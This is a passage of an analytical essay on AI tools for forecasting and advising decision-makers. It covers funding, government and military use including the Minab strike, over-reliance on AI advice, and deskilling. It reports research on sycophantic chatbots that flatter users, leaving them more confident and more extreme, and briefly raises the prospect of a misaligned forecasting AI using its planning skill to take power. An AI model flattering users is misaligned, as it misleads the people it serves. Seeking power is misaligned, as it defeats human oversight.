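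Rapid AI progress makes each month more important. Suppose everything happened four times faster, so the expected delay was 1.5 months and the standard deviation was three months. The tool would still have a 31 per cent chance without help, but a one-month speed-up would raise it to 43 per cent. But a month may also be harder to gain when everyone else is moving four times faster.

### General models overtake special-purpose work

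Researchers have often built human expertise into AI systems that more general methods with more computing power later overtook. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the "bitter lesson". In machine translation, for example, deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete.

Forecasting tools can fall behind quickly. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, report that a simple bot based on GPT-4o came fourth in the forecasting contest for the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the next contest, and 44th, second from last, in the one after that. They concluded in 2025 that the underlying model mattered most and that extra prompts and software added only marginal gains. xAI's fairly simple system later tied with Cassi's elaborate one, which also suggests that building complicated software around a model may not be worth the effort.

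Finnveden responds by looking for durable projects. These should benefit from growing computing power instead of relying on human expertise, and they should avoid problems that industry already has strong reasons to solve, such as making AI agents generally more capable. Software that writes and resolves forecasting questions meets the first criterion, because more computing power produces more questions to train on.

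Training a model on text in date order is another candidate. It would give researchers a series of models with different cutoff dates, so they could test long-range forecasting methods on past events. A developer has to choose this order before an expensive training run starts, and is unlikely to risk it unless smaller trials show that the model will be just as good. Outsiders could run those trials now.

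Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also prefer good datasets to scaffolds that fit only one model. Unlike Finnveden, who prefers improvements that last for years, they see some advantage in aiming for the near future, because it is easier to predict which methods will still be in use then. A brief improvement can be enough if it comes at a crucial time.

Short-lived work may also have indirect benefits. The people who do it learn skills they can use on later models, and an impressive demonstration might lead a government or an AI company to invest, even if nobody uses the original method again. Finnveden is only somewhat convinced by the second argument, because leaders may judge AI by how clever it seems in general and pay little attention to a forecasting score.

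### Companies build whatever pays

One market objection is that companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Another is that a donor's money may replace commercial investment instead of adding to it, in which case the tool arrives no sooner. And if AI soon makes software very easy to write, someone could quickly reproduce a tool that took years to build.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that these effects shrink the possible speed-up but don't think they eliminate it. The market might take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough to matter. Donors can also choose tools that companies have little reason to build, or work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs people's time. 80,000 Hours adds that a project can help even if a competitor overtakes it, because it may attract investment or produce knowledge that speeds up the next advance. It also warns that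 people who wait might get good tools only after AI is as capable as humans, when it could be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The best of these replies is to choose tools that companies neglect. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning describes what they are likely to neglect. AI companies have good reason to stop their models inventing court cases, because customers notice. They have less reason to fix subtle biases that don't affect sales. They have even less reason to fix flattery, because users often enjoy a little of it and the market rewards it. A donor is therefore more likely to add something by funding research on flattery than by funding research on invented citations.

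### What forecasting reveals about the room for philanthropy

Forecasting is the best test of these arguments because both the technical lead and the commercial interest can be observed. Metaculus found that the top five scaffolded bots in its autumn 2025 tournament scored 5 to 11 points more per question than simple bots using the same models. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress. Dividing 5 and 11 by 0.9 gives a range of roughly 6 to 12 months. The top five bots were probably lucky as well as good, so an ordinary scaffold would gain less.

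When Astral Codex Ten reported the nine-month figure in July 2026, the evidence behind it was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought the figure was too low. In November, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match the best humans by the end of the year. The two figures come from different methods, so they are weak evidence that the lead is shrinking.

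A lead of six to nine months shows that specialised work can bring a capability forward, but philanthropists may not be able to bring it forward by that much, because commercial startups built many of the leading systems. If a startup would have released a similar forecaster one month after a donor-funded one, the donor has brought the capability forward by only one month. In the close race above, that raises the tool's chance of arriving in time to 34 per cent, not 60.

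Commercial demand for forecasts is strong. Mantic raised $4 million in August 2025 from investors including the trading firm DRW, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) announced an investment in Preseen and said that investment funds, reinsurers and intelligence analysts already act on forecasts without checking how accurate they were. Preseen's system reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a financial incentive that few philanthropic projects offer their founders.

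Competitors can also copy this work quickly. Some of the top ten bots in the Metaculus tournament took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. After Alexander sent the startup FutureSearch a draft article that discussed causal forecasts, the company added them as a feature. His draft sped up the feature with almost no effort, but this also suggests that another customer's request would soon have had the same effect. Alexander expects the large AI companies to copy the startups.

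Donors played a part in the field's early development. Finnveden noted in 2024 that Coefficient Giving had paid FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests. FutureSearch now sells forecasts to the public. Nobody can tell how far it would have got without the grant, but paying for a test that a whole industry can use is a more plausible way to speed up forecasting than paying for one more competitor.

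Fast progress creates another problem for donors. Coefficient Giving expected AI forecasters to match or beat top superforecasters soon. It accepted grant applications until February 2026 for projects lasting six months to two years. By July, AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. A project funded to improve accuracy on ordinary questions could therefore have been overtaken before it was finished.

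Philanthropy can add more on questions that few customers will pay to have answered well. Traders want to know next month's inflation rate, but they have less use for a public test of whether AI can predict the effects of a treaty. Donors could pay for such tests, or for models trained only on data from before a strict cutoff date. Forethought thinks these models may be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting.

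### Would this work speed up AI as a whole?

Work on these tools could attract money and attention to AI, or improve abilities that make AI more dangerous. 80,000 Hours is particularly concerned about forecasting, because a system that predicts events well may also plan better, and a misaligned system could use that skill to take power from people.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that how much building a tool sooner would speed up AI progress depends on the tool. A negotiation tool is peripheral to AI progress. It might add a little to the excitement about AI, but it also takes talented people away from other AI work, so they expect the net effect to be very small. Automated research is different, because methods that speed up research in one field can spread to others. In that case, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the other preparation people could have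 done in the time lost to faster AI progress.

In the close race above, if speeding up the tool by nine months also brought the danger forward by one month, the tool would still come first 57 per cent of the time. But if speeding up the tool by one month also brought the danger forward by a month, the tool would be no more likely to come first, and every other precaution would have a month less to succeed.

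80,000 Hours argues that a small project adds almost nothing to the billions that companies already spend on AI, and that developers can choose safer tools, such as fact-checkers. Coefficient Giving similarly judged its grants too small to speed up AI much, and scoped the funding to avoid encouraging AI that acts on its own or deceives people. These replies are convincing about excitement and investment but less so about specific techniques, because a good method for training forecasters could spread to every AI company however little it cost to develop. Finnveden takes this into account by advising against work on training general models with AI-written text. It would help with forecasting, but it would be so useful for AI in general that companies will probably pursue it anyway.

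### When AI can build the tools itself

Once AI does most of the development work, Forethought expects computing power to become a main obstacle, alongside trust and ground truth. Anyone who could pay for enough computing power could build a strong tool quickly.

Spending more would then speed up development more directly than it does now. Suppose AI researchers could develop an excellent negotiator with $32 million of computing power, and that this cost halved every three months. A donor with only $1 million would have to wait 15 months. Forethought therefore wants AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders to take an interest before automated research arrives, so that they do not wait until the tools are trivially cheap.

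Some preparation depends on people and will still be slow even when AI is fast. Examples include collecting human judgements about which decisions were wise and recording researchers' discussions over several years. Forethought also recommends designing exercises in which AI systems train against one another and are rewarded for finding the truth. A model might learn a great deal from such an exercise before it could invent one.

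Getting people to trust a tool also takes time, and Forethought suggests putting early versions into use even if they are not yet very good. This risks trust lock-in, where a tool keeps its users' trust because it was adopted early and recommends itself, whether or not it deserves that trust. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first in any case, and that if careful developers hold back, a careless one may take their place. This argument is reasonable, but a careless developer can also use it to justify releasing a bad tool early.

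The best use of a donor's money will differ between tools. Companies fund forecasting tools and can prove how accurate they are, so donors have little need to help build trust in them. Misinformation trackers currently need editorial judgement, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. Once automation makes computing power the main requirement, propagandists will be able to build them just as easily. Forethought thinks this could make it more urgent to get trustworthy versions into use. It also suggests that public-spirited organisations with little money could test other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

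If Forethought is right about automation, paying programmers to write these tools now is less valuable than it looks, unless people will need the tools before automated research arrives. Slow work on data, testing and trust is a better investment.

### What deliberate efforts have produced

The largest organised attempt to start new projects has been the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship on AI for human reasoning, which ran from July to October 2025. The Foundation provided stipends of up to $50,000 and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows planned and built prototypes with advice from experts, then presented them to possible funders. Replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, a Foundation representative said that several projects were continuing, some with its support, but that further fellowships were uncertain.

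The Future of Life Foundation set aside roughly $200,000 in prizes for *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, a competition on how to investigate difficult questions. Entries are due in July 2026, and the Foundation prefers to give a few large awards rather than many small ones. The competition is part of a plan for shared infrastructure that would let people see where a claim came from and how others had assessed it.

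Other efforts have more varied aims. The free-speech organisation FIRE (2025) and the Cosmos Institute announced $1 million for open-source projects on AI and truth-seeking. The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* reports early prototypes from the first group, including a writing tool that preserves the author's own voice. Such a tool might well be useful, but it has little to do with preventing a reckless decision about superintelligence.

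The biggest planned source of money was Coefficient Giving's $8–10 million round, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026, although Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes.

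The forum post *Forecasting is way overrated, and we should stop funding it* goes further, calling forecasting a solution in search of a problem. Its author, who has done well in forecasting contests and made money on Polymarket, thinks donors should start with a problem and look for whatever solves it, instead of asking how forecasts might improve decisions. The same criticism would apply to a negotiation tool that no negotiator had asked for.

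Although some funders are leaving, EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 that mainly supports AI safety and governance but also lists forecasting as a supporting field. It expects much more philanthropic money to arrive soon and wants to make quick, early grants so that there are enough organisations to use it. On that view, if a fellowship starts two or three lasting organisations, they could be worth more than its prototypes.

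So far the visible results are prototypes, a few continuing projects and prizes. None of these funders appears to have published an estimate of how much sooner a tool arrived because of its money. That would be hard to calculate, but before funding a tool, a funder could at least record when it expected others to build one, then check later whether they had.

### How many people should work on this?

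In March 2025, Forethought suggested that about 30 per cent of the existential-risk field should focus on useful AI applications, and that the share could reasonably exceed half once those applications became very important. It argued that one person who improves an AI tool can direct a great deal of AI labour, and that few people had explored the area. Many projects can also run at the same time, whereas people trying to influence a government often compete for the same few opportunities.

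The few hundred people that 80,000 Hours has in mind would need good judgement and a willingness to start projects. 80,000 Hours says there are few jobs in the area, so many newcomers would have to create their own. It expects some of the work to achieve very little and some to do harm.

The two recommendations differ more in tone than in numbers, because Forethought's figure also covers risk-targeted applications, such as automated safety research and pandemic monitoring. Thirty per cent of a field of 1,500 people would be 450. If half of them worked on risk-targeted tools, 225 would be left for epistemic and coordination tools, which is close to what 80,000 Hours has in mind. The two organisations still disagree, since 80,000 Hours describes Forethought as more optimistic about having many more people in the area.

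Companies have since moved quickly on forecasting tools, and a new engineer may add little there, which supports 80,000 Hours' caution about forecasting. This is weaker evidence about tools for confidential verification or moral reasoning, which have less commercial backing. An extra person could make more difference to those tools, provided that somebody would use the result.

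## Would decision-makers use the tools, and would they decide better?

A good forecast helps a government only if a decision-maker reads it and chooses better because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives sound advice 90 per cent of the time, that ministers consult it on half of their major decisions, and that sound advice prevents half of the mistakes they would otherwise make. The tool would prevent 22.5 per cent of their mistakes (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). Perfect advice would raise that to 25 per cent, while getting ministers to consult the tool on every major decision would raise it to 45 per cent.

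### What agencies did with better forecasts

Governments could get better forecasts long before AI produced them. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won it and, as 80,000 Hours recounts, later became the company Good Judgment. The agencies also ran a classified prediction market for their own analysts for about a decade, but closed it in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2023) treats the market as a case of bureaucratic obstacles holding back a promising method.

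80,000 Hours admits that slow uptake by businesses, which should want good forecasts, could be evidence that the methods are less useful than they look. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden guesses that uptake is slow because good forecasting habits, though useful, don't help enough for an outsider who has them to outcompete experienced professionals who don't, and because professions change their habits slowly. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because people already measure AI with numerical scores and AI's other advantages will give them strong reasons to switch.

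Governments have adopted AI for other work. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism in August 2025 for saying that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

The heaviest known use of AI tools in high-stakes decisions is military. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. A Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there.

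But Maven helps commanders carry out a strategy, not choose one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that such systems don't address whether more strikes will bring victory, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with success. By July the American commander was reportedly running out of listed targets, yet the war went on. An institution may readily adopt AI that speeds up its existing work but still not want forecasts that give it reason to doubt that work. No government appears to have published a comparison of its strategic decisions with and without AI forecasts.

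### Why leaders may prefer a vague answer

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. A number would have been more useful to the State Department, but the vague phrase protected everyone because nobody could say afterwards that it was wrong.

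A numerical forecast also makes the person who receives it accountable. Suppose a minister approves a new AI system after reading that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If the accident happens, the opposition will ask why the minister ignored the warning, even if approval was a reasonable bet. A minister who never asked for a forecast can say that nobody could have known.

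Leaders may also punish unwelcome findings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a 2025 Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The assessment angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. Other analysts would then have reason to be wary of reporting unwelcome findings. Officials who choose an AI adviser and pass on its answers would still have careers to protect, even though the AI does not.

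Secrecy limits the advice too. An AI forecaster without access to classified plans may miss the most important facts. If it has access, so few people may be able to use it that nobody outside the leader's circle can challenge its forecasts. Clearer evidence makes self-deception harder, as Finnveden argues, but some leaders would rather not know, and they can avoid the evidence by not asking the AI for it.

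Decision-makers who receive only a finished forecast, such as a president told "35 per cent", can also miss some of the benefits of helping to make one. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that scenario exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think about unfamiliar possibilities, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

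### What happens when people decide with AI advice

Researchers have studied the last step, from advice to decision, mostly outside government. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

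People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying bird pictures, people scored 81 per cent, AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who were poor at the task were also poor at judging when to trust the AI.

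Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but later trials have found similar problems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a more encouraging 2025 trial, the same group asked 92 doctors how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, about level with GPT-4 alone, and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

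In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Given the full descriptions, the AI models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people using their usual methods. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. A minister who asks an AI forecaster a badly framed question could lose the benefit of its accuracy in the same way.

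Two experiments tested how AI assistance affects people's forecasts. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions. An AI assistant told to reason like a superforecaster improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker model that gave no predictions. So did an assistant that the researchers had made overconfident, which suggests that part of the gain came from working through the question with any capable model. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and predicted less accurately, than those who talked to colleagues. The experiment covered only one share over a short period, so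 it is weak evidence about AI's accuracy, but it suggests that colleagues can restrain overconfidence in a way that a chatbot may not.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. For a yes-or-no question, their combined effect is:

accuracy = r(1 − u) + (1 − r)(1 − v)

Here r is how often the AI is right, u is the share of its right answers that the person rejects, and v is the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and the person rejects a fifth of its right answers and accepts half of its wrong ones. The person will be right 77 per cent of the time (0.72 + 0.05). To beat the AI while still accepting half of its wrong answers, the person would have to reject less than 5.6 per cent of its right ones. If the AI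 were right 98 per cent of the time, that limit would fall to about 1 per cent.

So the better AI gets, the more human oversight reduces average accuracy. Oversight may still be worth having, because the formula counts every mistake equally. A general who wrongly overrides nine routine recommendations but stops one catastrophic strike may have done more good than harm.

The way a tool presents its advice can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before they saw the AI's answer, for instance by making them decide first or wait. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI immediately gave its answer and an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that expressions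 of uncertainty from the AI, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users agree with it less and answer more accurately.

Explanations of an AI's answers have a mixed record of preventing over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer to a hard task much easier to check, for example by highlighting the route through a maze. A briefing tool should therefore link to the one document that would prove its conclusion wrong, if there is one, before adding more argument.

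Under-reliance needs different remedies from over-reliance. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Showing users the AI's track record should help too, at least on questions like those in the record. But a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Constant reminders that the AI may be wrong would make credulous officials more careful, but they would also give stubborn officials another excuse to ignore it.

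### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible. Many people suspected that AI had caused the mistake, because American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

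Early reports blamed people rather than AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, The New York Times (2026) cited officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Albergotti's sources thought AI might well have caught the error, since software can compare old and new images, and a web search would have found the school.

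In July, Cohen reported that military databases had contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

Later reports gave AI a larger role. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as one cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The article's headline mentions only the AI system. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final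 decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left an old error in the database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and commanders could have accepted the recommendation while dismissing the warnings. The commanders would then have relied too much on one part of their software and too little on another. But nobody outside the military can yet confirm this. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites a Bloomberg report that officials meant to hold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

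More accurate software would not have helped commanders who were ignoring correct warnings. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike, though one official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

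*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the earlier introduction of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. But President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have caused the rise.

### Warnings and briefings for one person

Forethought has sketched tools that might stop a leader from making this kind of mistake. A "deep briefing" tool would act like a chief of staff. It would prompt the user for details of the decision, read relevant emails and files, look for historical precedents, and identify who has a stake in the outcome and how much power they have. It would then stress-test several options and write a short brief, which the user could expand or rerun with different assumptions.

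"Reflection scaffolding" is for people who have the facts but may not be thinking clearly about them. An AI coach would mostly listen, ask questions, and push back where something seemed wrong. It might help a company director work out whether they really want to release a product or are just afraid of looking timid.

A "guardian angel" would run alongside its user's email and documents, looking for risky actions and for signs of haste or exhaustion. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. It could also alert a trusted third party if the user had agreed. Forethought suggests starting with a plug-in that catches angry emails.

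Forethought considers all three broadly feasible, but says current models do worse when a decision depends heavily on unusual details, as many leaders' decisions do. A guardian angel must also be very reliable before people will put up with it. Suppose it checks 1,000 actions, five of which would be serious mistakes. If it catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 995, its user will see about 54 warnings, about 50 of them false. A busy person would soon learn to dismiss all the warnings, including the four correct ones.

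Forethought worries that the people with most to gain from reflection tools may be the least likely to adopt them. It singles out leaders in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots could affect everyone. It suggests marketing a guardian-angel tool as a way of "catching silly mistakes", which sounds less insulting than improving someone's judgement.

### Showing leaders what the advice can do

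Finnveden wants AI companies and governments to see good AI advice as early as possible, partly so that they invest in it. Outsiders might also notice how large an advantage the companies were about to gain in understanding events, and demand more transparency. An AI adviser that starts work early also has more time to build a track record, which people could later use to judge whether it deserves trust.

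Finnveden tentatively suggests that developers should perfect their tools outside government first, since working with officials involves more friction. For the longer term, Forethought's 2024 essay proposes a non-partisan agency that would use AI to inform government decisions, or check whether other departments' AI systems were truth-seeking.

The trials with doctors suggest that a demonstration should test whether an AI tool improves its users' decisions, rather than how well the tool scores on its own. GPT-4 was better than the doctors at diagnosis, but giving it to them hardly helped. To test a tool with officials, a ministry could have them record a decision and their confidence in it, then read the AI's advice and decide again. After a year or two, the ministry could see how often the advice had changed a decision and, in cases where the outcome made it possible to tell, whether the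 change was for the better.

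## Does relying on AI weaken human judgement?

The fear is that people will rely on AI for thinking so heavily that they can no longer judge well without it or check its output, a condition called epistemic dependence. A trial can test whether AI advice improves an official's next decision, but not how ten years of taking that advice affects the official's judgement.

People often conflate four worries about relying on AI. Individuals may lose skills they no longer practise. They may keep their skills but stop checking what AI tells them. People who consult the same few models may come to think alike. And society may hand decisions over to AI and be unable to take them back. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, every official in a ministry might still be able to write a good forecast while the ministry bases all its plans on one chatbot's forecasts.

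### When dependence does no harm

Some dependence is normal. As Marchal and colleagues point out, nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. Calculators are almost never wrong, and anyone who doubts one can check the answer on another. Doctors make more mistakes than calculators, but patients can get a second opinion, and medical schools keep training people who can recognise bad treatment.

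Depending on a source is mostly harmless if it is reliable, someone independent can still check it, and users can switch to another. An AI forecaster with a public record could meet those conditions, but an AI adviser on the rights of digital minds could not, because nobody has a way to check its answers.

Forethought is "somewhat worried" about epistemic dependence but ranks it below epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in. That ranking seems right to me. Being unable to reason without a truthful adviser harms people only if the adviser fails or becomes unavailable, but it also makes them much less likely to notice a failure.

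### Do people lose skills?

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, explains that delegating a task takes away chances to repeat it, receive correction and consolidate what one has learnt. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Two studies measured how well doctors did without the software after a period of using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors in Norway.

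| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced |
| Design | Comparison of periods before and after clinics introduced AI | Planned trial: without AI, with AI, then without it again |
| What counted as a success | Finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous | Finding at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate without AI, before using it | 28.4% | 29.7% |
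| Success rate without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 30.0% |

AI may not have caused the fall in the Polish study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after results like this as a reason for further research, not as proof.

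The Norwegian trial was better designed but small. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error was wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations while they had the software, up from 31.9 per cent before. Once it was removed, they did no better or worse than before, after adjustment for differences between patients.

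Both studies followed people who had learnt the job before AI arrived. The larger loss may come from people who never learn to do it as well without AI. Suppose doctors work for 40 years, and those trained with AI reach only 70 per cent of their predecessors' unaided skill. Average unaided skill would then fall by 0.75 percentage points a year (30 ÷ 40) as older doctors retired, although no individual doctor had lost any. A study lasting a few months could not detect this decline. It also could not show whether medical schools would notice and change their training, so short studies could also make the long-term outlook seem worse than it is.

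### Learning with AI

Students are the group most likely never to learn a skill because they rely on AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, drew on 1,686 papers but found only 52 studies that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently.

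In one of these studies, 211 American undergraduates learnt about an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones with it, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for drafts may have been weaker learners to begin with. In another study, AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation faster but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts.

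A study of students using an online mathematics platform, outside the laboratory, found that after ChatGPT's release they spent less time on practice problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the kind of problem that was easy to paste.

Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when they learnt no more from it, so people may not be able to tell whether a tool is helping them. The Stanford review found some gains that lasted between three days and a week, but no evidence about longer periods. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in more optimistic summaries of this research, so those summaries deserve caution.

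### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time, so it makes sense to check a source less as it becomes more reliable. Suppose it costs £50 for an official to check an AI briefing, and each error that gets through costs £1,000. If one briefing in ten contains an error, a check saves £100 on average and is worth doing. If the rate falls to one in fifty, a check saves only £20, so the official sensibly stops. But if an update later raises the error rate to one in ten again, the official may not notice, because they are no longer checking.

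Sánchez describes a similar problem in hospitals, where a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed poorly in routine use without being detected. An outside evaluation found that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the system gave the first a higher risk score only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Knowing about the danger may not be enough to protect people, since wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained in AI's limitations.

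Flattery makes people even less likely to check an AI's answers, because disagreement often prompts people to think again. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to agree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers higher and trusted the flattering model more.

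*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with political opinions. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A minister who chose an AI adviser because it seemed fair could therefore end up with a flattering one.

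These experiments measured opinions soon after a conversation, so they can't show whether the effects of flattery would accumulate over years or whether people would learn to discount it, as many do with advertising.

### Thinking alike

A language model tends to give its most typical answers, so people who ask the same model for ideas get similar ones. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch re-examined experiments in which people had brainstormed with and without ChatGPT. When people were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those produced without it. Using several models may not help much, because in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended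 questions.

Similar thinking damages collective judgement even when it makes each person more accurate. If n analysts each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average forecast is:

error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose 100 analysts working without AI have typical errors of 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average will typically be wrong by 4.6 points. Now suppose an AI assistant cuts each analyst's typical error to 8 points but raises the correlation to 0.5. Their average will now typically be wrong by 5.7 points, even though each analyst has improved. These numbers are invented, and a large enough gain in individual accuracy would outweigh the higher correlation. But an agency that tested the assistant on one analyst at a time would miss the decline in the group's accuracy.

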